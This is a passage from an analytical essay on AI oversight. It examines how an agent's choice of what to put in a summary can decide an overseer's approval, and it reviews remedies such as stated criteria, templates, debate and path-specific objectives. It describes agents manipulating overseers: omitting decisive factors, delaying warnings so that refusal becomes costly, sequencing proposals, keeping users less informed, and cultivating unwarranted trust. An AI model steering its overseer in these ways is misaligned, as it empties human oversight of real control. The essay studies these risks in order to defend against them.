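The difference affects the value of asking. Suppose plan A would destroy some homes, and the agent doesn't know how much the overseer cares about them. Plan A is worth 10 if she cares little and −10 if she cares a lot. Plan B is worth 4 either way. The agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she cares little.

| What the agent does | Value if she cares little (70%) | Value if she cares a lot (30%) | Expected value |
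|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses plan A without asking | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Chooses plan B without asking | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, and mentions the homes | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Asks, but leaves out the homes | 10 | −10 | 4 |

If the summary mentions the homes, she picks A when she cares little about them and B when she cares a lot, which raises the expected value by 4.2. If the summary omits them, she always picks A, and the agent gains nothing by asking her. She has the same authority in both cases, but deferring to her adds value only to the extent that the summary allows her own knowledge to change the decision.

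In an intermediate case, the agent mentions the homes in the last line, and a third of the overseers who care about them miss it. The expected value is then 6.8.

In this example the worse summary gets the more predictable reply. The agent is certain she will pick A if the summary leaves out the homes, but only 70 per cent sure if it mentions them. Her reply therefore carries no information in the first case and about 0.88 bits in the second. An agent that is sure of the answer before it asks should check whether its summary is the reason. But an unpredictable reply isn't necessarily useful. If the summary were so muddled that she tossed a coin, her reply would be as unpredictable as possible, and the expected value would be 4 again.

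As with the old customer records, asking becomes less useful the surer the agent is of what the overseer wants. If the agent knew exactly what she wanted and were completely sure of it, the objection would be right, because asking would add nothing, however good the summary.

Mentioning the consideration that matters may not be enough either. In the original flood-defence example, the overseer who counts wildlife three times should choose a different plan from the one who counts it once. But both choose the same plan if they see a summary with only five of the six considerations, even when wildlife is one of the five. So even a careful and sincere answer might not reveal which of the two overseers the agent was working for.

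### The power to refuse

An overseer can also protect herself by rejecting a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far this power protects people who can't write the proposals themselves. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, proposes a single figure to local voters. If they reject it, a fallback already set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

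Suppose there is one chooser and outcomes lie along a line. The chooser's favourite outcome is 0, the proposer's is 8, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own favourite. If refusing leaves things at −6, the chooser will accept anything from −6 to 6, assuming she accepts when indifferent, so the proposer offers 6. If refusing leaves things at −2, the most he can get is 2.

The proposer gains a great deal from writing the proposal, since she would have picked 0 herself. But he can't leave her worse off than the fallback, because she would refuse. The worse the fallback is for her, the further he can move her. Romer and Rosenthal point out that most voters may therefore be better off if an official can raise some tax without their approval, since a refusal would no longer close the schools.

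Oregon later made a similar change. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often had little or nothing to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, districts could always spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote.

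The officials in this model can't alter the fallback, but an agent might. Suppose it waits until ten minutes before the server stops to warn the overseer that a disk is full, and offers to delete old records. Refusing now means a crash, so she may accept a deletion she would have refused a week earlier. The agent could have caused this without any bad intention, just by reporting late.

Repeated proposals can weaken a group's veto. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) consider a proposer who can put a series of policies to a legislature, choosing each one after seeing the result of the previous vote (*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*). In many settings, including the division of a budget, she ends up with her favourite policy whatever policy was in place at the start, even though the voters understand what she is doing. This depends on the voters wanting different things,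 so that different majorities can pass different steps. A single overseer with steady preferences is safer, but an agent that answers to a committee might get its way through a similar series of proposals.

### Approving what she can't see

The veto gives this protection only if the overseer knows what she is accepting. Suppose plan B goes ahead unless she approves plan A. If she cares a lot about the homes and knows that A would destroy them, she refuses and gets 4. If the summary leaves out the homes, she approves A and gets −10.

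*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) studies voters who know what happens if a proposal fails but can't see exactly what it contains. The proposer has no reason to compromise, because voters wouldn't notice, so he proposes his favourite policy. Whether it passes depends on what voters expect someone like him to want.

Suppose the chooser whose favourite outcome is 0 and whose fallback is −6 thinks the proposer's favourite is equally likely to be 1 or 8. She expects to end up 4.5 units from her favourite, which is closer than the fallback's 6, so she approves. Half the time she gets 8, which is worse than the fallback. If she could see the proposal, a proposer who wanted 8 would have to offer 6.

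An overseer who allows for what the summary leaves out still does no worse on average than the fallback, as long as her expectations are right. An overseer who treats the summary as complete doesn't have this protection.

Voters can make up for some of their ignorance with clues that are easy to get. If putting a proposal on the ballot costs a lot, someone who pays must want a large change, so a voter who is fairly happy with the status quo should vote against it. Lupia tested this in laboratory elections.

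| What voters could learn | Elections won by the option an informed majority would prefer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the proposal | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| That the proposer had paid to make it | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Everything | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

An AI agent gives up almost nothing by asking for approval, so its overseer doesn't get this clue. Endorsements can help too. In an exit poll after California's 1988 votes on insurance reform, Lupia found that people who knew only what the main interest groups wanted had voted much like similar people who knew the details of the measures.

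### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn what some possible projects are worth. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because some of the projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. If neither does, they do nothing.

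Suppose the subordinate always knows what the projects are worth, while the boss has time to find out for only one decision in five. The boss has formal authority over every decision, but the subordinate has real authority over four out of five. She can reasonably approve those without checking if what he wants is good enough for her. She can also start checking more often if his recommendations turn out badly.

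Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in a busy boss, because a subordinate who expects to get his way will work harder at finding good projects. An agent that has no preferred plan and does its best anyway would not work harder for this reason. The reviewers at the software company still had formal authority over every change they approved without comment, but their real authority depended on how many of those changes they had understood.

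### The off-switch game

AI researchers have also asked when an agent would do best to leave a decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed the standard model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who will either let it act or switch it off.

If asking has no downside, the calculation is the same as in the customer-records example. When the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 7. In general, if *U* is the action's value to her and E stands for the average, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the greater of E[*U*] and 0, which is the best the robot can do by itself.

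The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the person mostly choosing well. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*. Waiting is then better than acting only if she is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it always acted. A bad summary makes her wrong more often, which weakens the robot's reason for asking her.

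*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how sure of itself a robot should be. A very sure robot has little reason to let an unreliable person switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and is of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026), citing work by Milli and others, adds that a robot with a good idea of what people want can serve them better by acting on it than by obeying every instruction when those people make mistakes. In that case, deference needs a justification other than better results.

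A robot may also be penalised for sending messages, and in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) the penalty grows with the length of the message. If the robot is certain what the person wants, it never leaves the decision to her, even if she is perfectly rational, because asking brings a penalty and can't improve the result. The paper concludes that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages. So designers who reward an agent for brief reports could also give it a reason to stop asking.

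### When each side knows something

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but an overseer who relies on summaries does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

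| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't describe the code, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average result is 1.

The assistant and the user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she still agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly well-meaning assistant with a perfectly rational user does best by sometimes not asking.

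A one-word summary is enough to change this. If the assistant can tell her "legacy" or "modern", she can make the right choice in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. The assistant then does best by asking every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by always leaving the decision to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed.

They also prove the reverse, so the objection that asking is a formality is partly right. The agent never needs to ask if it already observes everything relevant that the person observes, or if she can tell it everything relevant beforehand. For an overseer, "everything relevant" includes what she wants, so an agent could know far more than she does about flood walls and still need her answer.

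Between these extremes, better communication can make the agent ask less. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, and the average result is 1. If she sees the full number, the average rises to 1.33, but the assistant does best to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the assistant send longer messages can have the same effect. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how much its overseer decides.

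These results assume a user who draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who draws no conclusion from it. Giving her more information can then make the average result worse, so an agent that wants only the best result for her might have a reason to keep her less informed. They leave open how often these cases arise outside constructed examples.

### A mentor who sees the whole record

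*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more cautious agent, which has many theories of how the world works. It keeps enough of the most plausible ones to account for, say, 95 per cent of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these theories predicts, then follows the plan whose worst result is best. If even that plan could be worth nothing, or if the agent's human mentor seems likely to do much better, the mentor chooses the action instead.

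Cohen and Hutter prove that if such an agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This covers disasters its designers never thought of, as long as the agent's theories are rich enough to represent them. One of its theories matches the truth until the disaster happens and then predicts no reward ever again. While the agent still takes that theory seriously, any plan that causes the disaster has a worst case of zero.

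The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 1 − (1 − *β*)/(*cw*), where *β* is the share of belief that the agent's chosen theories must cover, *w* is the weight the agent first gave to the true theory, and *c* is the weight of the disaster theory relative to the true one. If *cw* is 0.01, raising *β* from 0.95 to 0.9999 raises the guaranteed minimum probability of safety from zero to 99 per cent.

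The guarantee makes an exception for actions that the mentor chooses, so it matters what the mentor can see. In the model, his choice can depend on the complete record of actions, observations and rewards, which nobody summarizes for him. The proof also covers any other mentor whose choices follow some policy based on the record, which could include a person who reads only a shortened version.

The guarantee is less useful when the mentor relies on summaries. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a disaster will probably never happen, provided people can trust the mentor not to cause it. An engineer who sees that a reactor is overheating probably won't restart it, but might order the restart after reading a summary that left out the temperature. The theorem would still be true, because the mentor gave the order. They also prove that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor, but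 this is less reassuring if the mentor is badly informed.

Cohen and Hutter's mentor also chooses from all the available actions, while an overseer usually approves or rejects a proposal. They note that a mentor who only monitors an agent may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for him to have taken by accident. An overseer who judges such a plan from a summary is even more likely to miss the problem, because the summary may leave out some of the steps.

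The design is an ideal that no computer could run in full, and the agent asks its mentor less and less as it learns. But it shows that an agent can be very careful about when to ask even if no one has settled what the mentor needs to see.

### When asking is empty

If an agent knows everything its overseer knows, including what she wants, it can make the right decision without her. Asking is then useful only if she values making the decision herself, as a patient may with her own operation, or if someone needs to check whether the agent knows as much as it thinks it does. The second reason will apply to most agents for a long time, because an agent that is wrong about its overseer may be just as confident as one that is right.

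Asking the overseer is pointless in a worse way when she would give the same answer whatever she wanted. The agent then has not consulted her wishes at all, but the record shows she approved the plan. If the plan goes wrong, people may blame her for a decision she had no real chance to make differently.

Asking the overseer still has a point when overseers who want different things would answer differently after reading the same summary, or when an overseer who knows what she is refusing has a bearable alternative. Either condition can hold even if the summary steers her. Mentioning the homes, rather than leaving them out, moves an overseer who cares a lot about them from plan A to plan B, which makes her 14 points better off. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is that kind of overseer, so this change accounts for the whole 4.2-point gain from asking.

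## Ways to reduce the summariser's hold on the choice

Designers and overseers can make an overseer's answer depend more on what she wants, but someone always has to choose what the summary contains. Each remedy in this section either gives part of that choice to someone other than the agent or settles part of it before the case comes up.

### Stating criteria first

An overseer can tell the agent what matters to her before it writes the summary, as Armstrong suggested for the valet and the photographs. The agent then uses her weights instead of its own to choose what to include. If the flood-defence overseer says she would give wildlife ten points, the three largest considerations are wildlife, cost and homes. A summary of those three leads her to plan A, as the full list would. Without her instruction, the agent would probably have left wildlife out.

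The remedy is weaker when her weights are close to the agent's. If she gives wildlife three points, it ties for third place with building time and protection. A is now ahead by one point on the full list, but a summary of cost, homes and protection leads her to B. The agent therefore still decides the outcome when it chooses which of the three tied factors to include.

She should state her criteria early because people tend to adjust them to suit an option they already favour. In three studies reported in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants assigned men and women to jobs stereotyped as male or female. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, though they didn't think the male and female applicants had different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants'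 gender, the discrimination disappeared. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues) has since re-examined gender discrimination in hiring as part of a replication project, so one should not treat the original result as settled.

According to *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice*, someone who starts to prefer an option often evaluates later information in its favour. If the agent asked the overseer for her criteria after showing her a summary that put plan A ahead, those criteria might already favour A.

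Stating criteria takes thought, and she may forget something. An agent could prompt her with a list, but whoever wrote the list would then influence what she thinks of. She may also have good reason to change her criteria after reading about the plans, and a record of the first version would at least show her what she changed. None of this evidence comes from human overseers instructing AI agents.

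### A template fixed in advance

A town could instead require every report on a flood project to cover the same headings. This mainly protects against a writer who prefers one plan. If he wants plan A and knows the scores, he can always pick one of the 9 three-item summaries, out of 20 possible, that lead to it. If he has to pick three of the six headings before anyone has compared the plans, and can't guess how they will score, he has only a 45 per cent chance of picking one of those 9.

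The template still influences the choice. The headings "cost, protection and homes" lead to B, while "cost, building time and homes" lead to A. If the town's form has no heading for wildlife, the town will neglect wildlife in every project, whereas an agent that chose afresh each time might make different mistakes. But residents can read the form, notice the missing heading and have it added, which is easier than checking hundreds of separate choices by an agent.

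The rule should also cover empty headings. Cao and Sun imagine a panel that presents studies from two research organisations with opposite aims. Before anyone knows the results, the panel registers the studies and fixes how prominent each will be. An organisation may withhold a result, but it can't give the space to a more favourable one. Similarly, an agent with nothing to report under "wildlife" should leave a visible gap instead of writing a second paragraph about cost.

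With a template, the reader has to read headings that don't matter in a particular case and misses unusual points that do. A final heading for "anything else important" would help with the unusual points, but the agent would again choose what to include there. The trials of patient decision aids support careful formats in general, but they compared whole aids with usual care. They don't show how a fixed form would affect someone overseeing an AI agent.

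### Naming what would reverse the result

An agent can add a line about what it left out. A bare list of omissions reminds the reader that something is missing, much like the note that halved the neglect in Enke's experiment. The agent can help her more by saying which omissions would change her decision.

Checking omitted factors one at a time can miss a combination that reverses the result. Suppose the agent's summary shows cost, building time and homes, which together favour plan A over plan B by 3 points. Adding protection alone makes it a tie, and adding upkeep or wildlife alone leaves A ahead. The agent could truthfully report that no single omitted factor would reverse the result, even though protection and upkeep together would, and the full list favours B. With three omitted factors there are seven combinations to check, and with twenty there are more than a million. The simplest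 solution is for the agent to work out the answer from the full list and say so if it differs from the summary's.

That answer still depends on the agent's weights, but the agent can tell the overseer how different her weights would have to be to change the answer. The table shows when plan A would win if she changed the weight of one consideration and kept the others the same.

| Consideration | Plan A wins if she multiplies its weight by |
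|---|---|
| Cost | more than 1.25 |
| Building time | more than 1.33 |
| Wildlife | more than 2 |
| Upkeep | less than 0.5 |
| Protection in the worst floods | less than 0.67 |
| Homes lost | less than 0.75 |

The agent might write, "Plan B is slightly better, but A is better if you care about wildlife more than twice as much as I assumed." This sentence leads the original overseer to B and the one who gives wildlife three times the weight to A, which none of the 20 three-item summaries could do. The overseer needs to know how much weight the agent gave wildlife, perhaps expressed as what it would give up to save a particular wood.

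If there is room for only one such condition, somebody has to choose it. A rule to name the smallest change would pick cost or homes, each at 25 per cent, and leave out wildlife again. The overseer could avoid this by naming the consideration she is least sure the agent understands.

In the closest test, Lee and colleagues restored missing context to summaries of company reports, and about a third of the flipped decisions changed back. The researchers already knew which decisions had flipped, and the readers were language models. The result therefore doesn't show whether an agent can identify the decisive omission beforehand, or whether a person would use the added line correctly.

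### Several summaries side by side

Two agents could summarise the same file without seeing each other's work, and software could mark the points that only one of them mentioned. If one summary covers cost, building time and homes, and the other covers cost, protection and homes, they lead the overseer to different plans. The software would mark building time and protection, so the overseer could check the two points on which the result depends.

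She now reads four considerations instead of three. A single agent could also have shown her four, so the extra benefit of using more than one is that she learns that honest summaries of this decision conflict.

But neither summary mentions wildlife. If three agents each picked three considerations at random, there would be a one in eight chance that all of them missed it. Agents that learned from similar text may well rank considerations in the same way, so all three could miss wildlife every time. Whoever selects the agents therefore influences how much weight their agreement deserves.

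Cost is a minor obstacle to checking summaries against their source. When Lee and colleagues had an agent do this with two models' summaries, the cost of running the models on the company filings rose from $6.69 to $9.07. But the agent output only the better summary and the study involved no human readers, so it did not test whether readers benefit from seeing the disagreements between summaries.

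### Summarisers on opposite sides

Designers can give two agents opposite tasks instead of hoping that they will differ. If each flood-defence plan has an advocate who can make three points, the overseer sees all six considerations, but if they can make only two each, she sees a tie and learns nothing about wildlife or upkeep.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 proof by Ravindran and Cui that rival senders with exactly opposite aims reveal everything under a technical condition. In a standard model, that condition can hold only if the reader has a different best action for every possible situation, so an overseer who can only say yes or no can't meet it when there are more than two situations.

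Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, also account for the effort of reading. Two firms each have a product that is good with probability *μ*, and each decides how much a buyer can learn about its own product. The buyer must pick one. Her effort in learning is *k* times the average squared distance between her beliefs before and after. Full information from both firms is an equilibrium only if *k* is above 1/2 and *μ* lies between 1/(4*k*) and 1 − 1/(4*k*). If *k* is 1, for example, *μ* must be between 25 and 75 per cent.

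Firms here disclose more when reading takes more effort, because the buyer then examines only one product. If the firm selling it hides something, she can examine the other product instead and choose just as well, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. When reading is free, a firm does better if even its worst report leaves a little doubt, because the buyer then examines the other product too and comes back to the first if the other is certainly bad.

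The buyer doesn't use all the information the firms offer. If *k* is 1 and *μ* is 50 per cent, she studies one product until she is either 25 or 75 per cent sure that it is good, and ignores the other. She then chooses a good product 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she knew nothing and 75 per cent if she knew everything. The model always has an equilibrium in which neither firm reveals anything, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that firms will share information.

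In Cao and Sun's August 2026 model, the reader takes selected evidence at face value. In their example of the 9s and 4s, showing equal numbers of each gave an average of 6.5 instead of the true 5. They recommend giving the advocates equal opportunities rather than equal amounts of speech. Suppose each advocate has 50 pieces of evidence, 10 with the value 9 and 40 with the value 4, and each piece has its own reserved space. If one advocate shows her ten 9s and the other shows his forty 4s, the reader sees an average of 5. If both could use their empty spaces to make what they show more prominent, and used all of them, the reader's average would return to 6.5.

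An equal split may fail if the advocates have different kinds of evidence. Let Γ₁ be the average amount by which the first advocate's evidence errs in her favour, counting unfavourable pieces as zero, and let Γ₂ be the same for the second. The first advocate should get Γ₂/(Γ₁ + Γ₂) of the space. If Γ₁ is 3 and Γ₂ is 1, she gets a quarter. Somebody has to estimate these amounts before seeing the evidence. Even with the right split, the reader can reach the decision that the full evidence would support but still doesn't see what the advocates withheld.

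Competing advisers can help even if their biases aren't exact opposites. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor with several AI advisers that all aim to help patients recover but each favour a different company's drugs. If the biases cancel out, an average of the advisers' aims matches the doctor's. The researchers prove that competition can then serve her as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that she knows how each adviser will behave and that a perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to the best decision. An overseer who cares about wildlife gets no such guarantee if none of the competing agents gives wildlife any weight.

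Experiments with people have tested debates between AI systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading three short rounds of debate. Other participants instead questioned a single copy assigned to defend either the true or the false statement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison on claims about COVID-19.

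| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser on science and technology | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate on COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser on COVID-19 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Results were mixed when Carro and colleagues replaced the people with weaker language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. The earlier work they review also had mixed results. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and an overseer is in roughly the same position as that judge.

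All the questions in these experiments had right answers, so the results don't show whether opposed agents would help an overseer weigh homes against wildlife. Someone also has to choose which plans get an advocate. Two advocates for plans A and B may never mention a third plan, and an advocate for a hopeless plan would create false balance.

### Questions and access to the source

An agent can attach the full file and answer questions about it. The overseer can then fill in omissions she suspects without reading more than she wants to, but she may not know what to ask. Suppose the summary shows cost, building time and homes, so she leans towards plan A by 3 points, and she asks about wildlife. The honest answer increases A's lead to 4 points, further from the result the full list would give, because she didn't ask about protection or upkeep. She would do better to ask for the strongest point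 against the plan she is leaning towards. The agent would then mention protection, which brings her back to a tie.

A summariser's answers to questions are also summaries, so it still chooses what goes into them. In the debate experiments, accuracy fell slightly in both comparisons involving a single adviser, which shows that questioning isn't enough when the adviser is defending an answer. An agent with no preferred plan might do better, but these experiments didn't test one.

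The overseer should have the file before she approves a plan. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumer choices in which people did not particularly seek information favouring the option they preferred until they had chosen it. One of the studies confirmed that they did so afterwards. An overseer who opens the file before approving a plan may therefore search it fairly evenly, even if she interprets what she finds in favour of the plan the summary put first. However, the participants were choosing products, so the finding may not apply to checking an AI agent's work.

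### Taking away the reward for steering

The remaining remedy, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, is to train agents so that they gain nothing by influencing the *delicate* parts of a situation. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy for deliberate influence to harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

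For a summariser, one can draw this as four boxes: the summary, the overseer's understanding, her choice and the agent's reward. Arrows run from the summary to her understanding, then to her choice, then to the reward. Her choice might affect the reward because the agent earns more when a project finishes quickly. Another arrow runs directly from her understanding to the reward, because the designers also quiz her on the facts.

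Suppose plan A earns the agent 10 points, plan B earns 4, and the quiz earns up to 5. One summary leads the decision-maker to choose A and score 3 on the quiz, for a total of 13. A clearer summary leads her to choose B and score 5, for a total of 9. An ordinary agent learns to write the first summary. A *path-specific objective* instead calculates the reward using the choice she would have made after reading some default summary. If that choice is B, the first summary earns 7 and the clearer one earns 9. If it is A, they earn 13 and 15. The clearer summary earns more in both cases because the agent's reward no longer depends on how its summary affects her choice.

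The agent can still gain by helping her understand, which partly answers Byrnes's objection to indifferent agents. But whoever writes the quiz now influences the summary. If the quiz has no question about wildlife, the agent has no reason to mention it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two small simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he were still in the way, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

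The second simulation modelled a system that recommends articles, with users' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. The flood-defence decision isn't stable, because an innocent choice between building time and protection changes which plan the town builds. That agent had no preferred plan, so the new objective wouldn't change its steering. The objective would help against an agent that had learned in training to prefer quick projects.

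The method is also hard to apply in practice. Beliefs are hard to observe, and when an agent takes a series of actions, experiments alone generally can't measure the effects that the method depends on. Designers also have to decide what to treat as delicate. If they protect only the overseer's choice between the plans, and her rating of the agent counts towards its reward, the agent may still gain by making her trust it more than she should.
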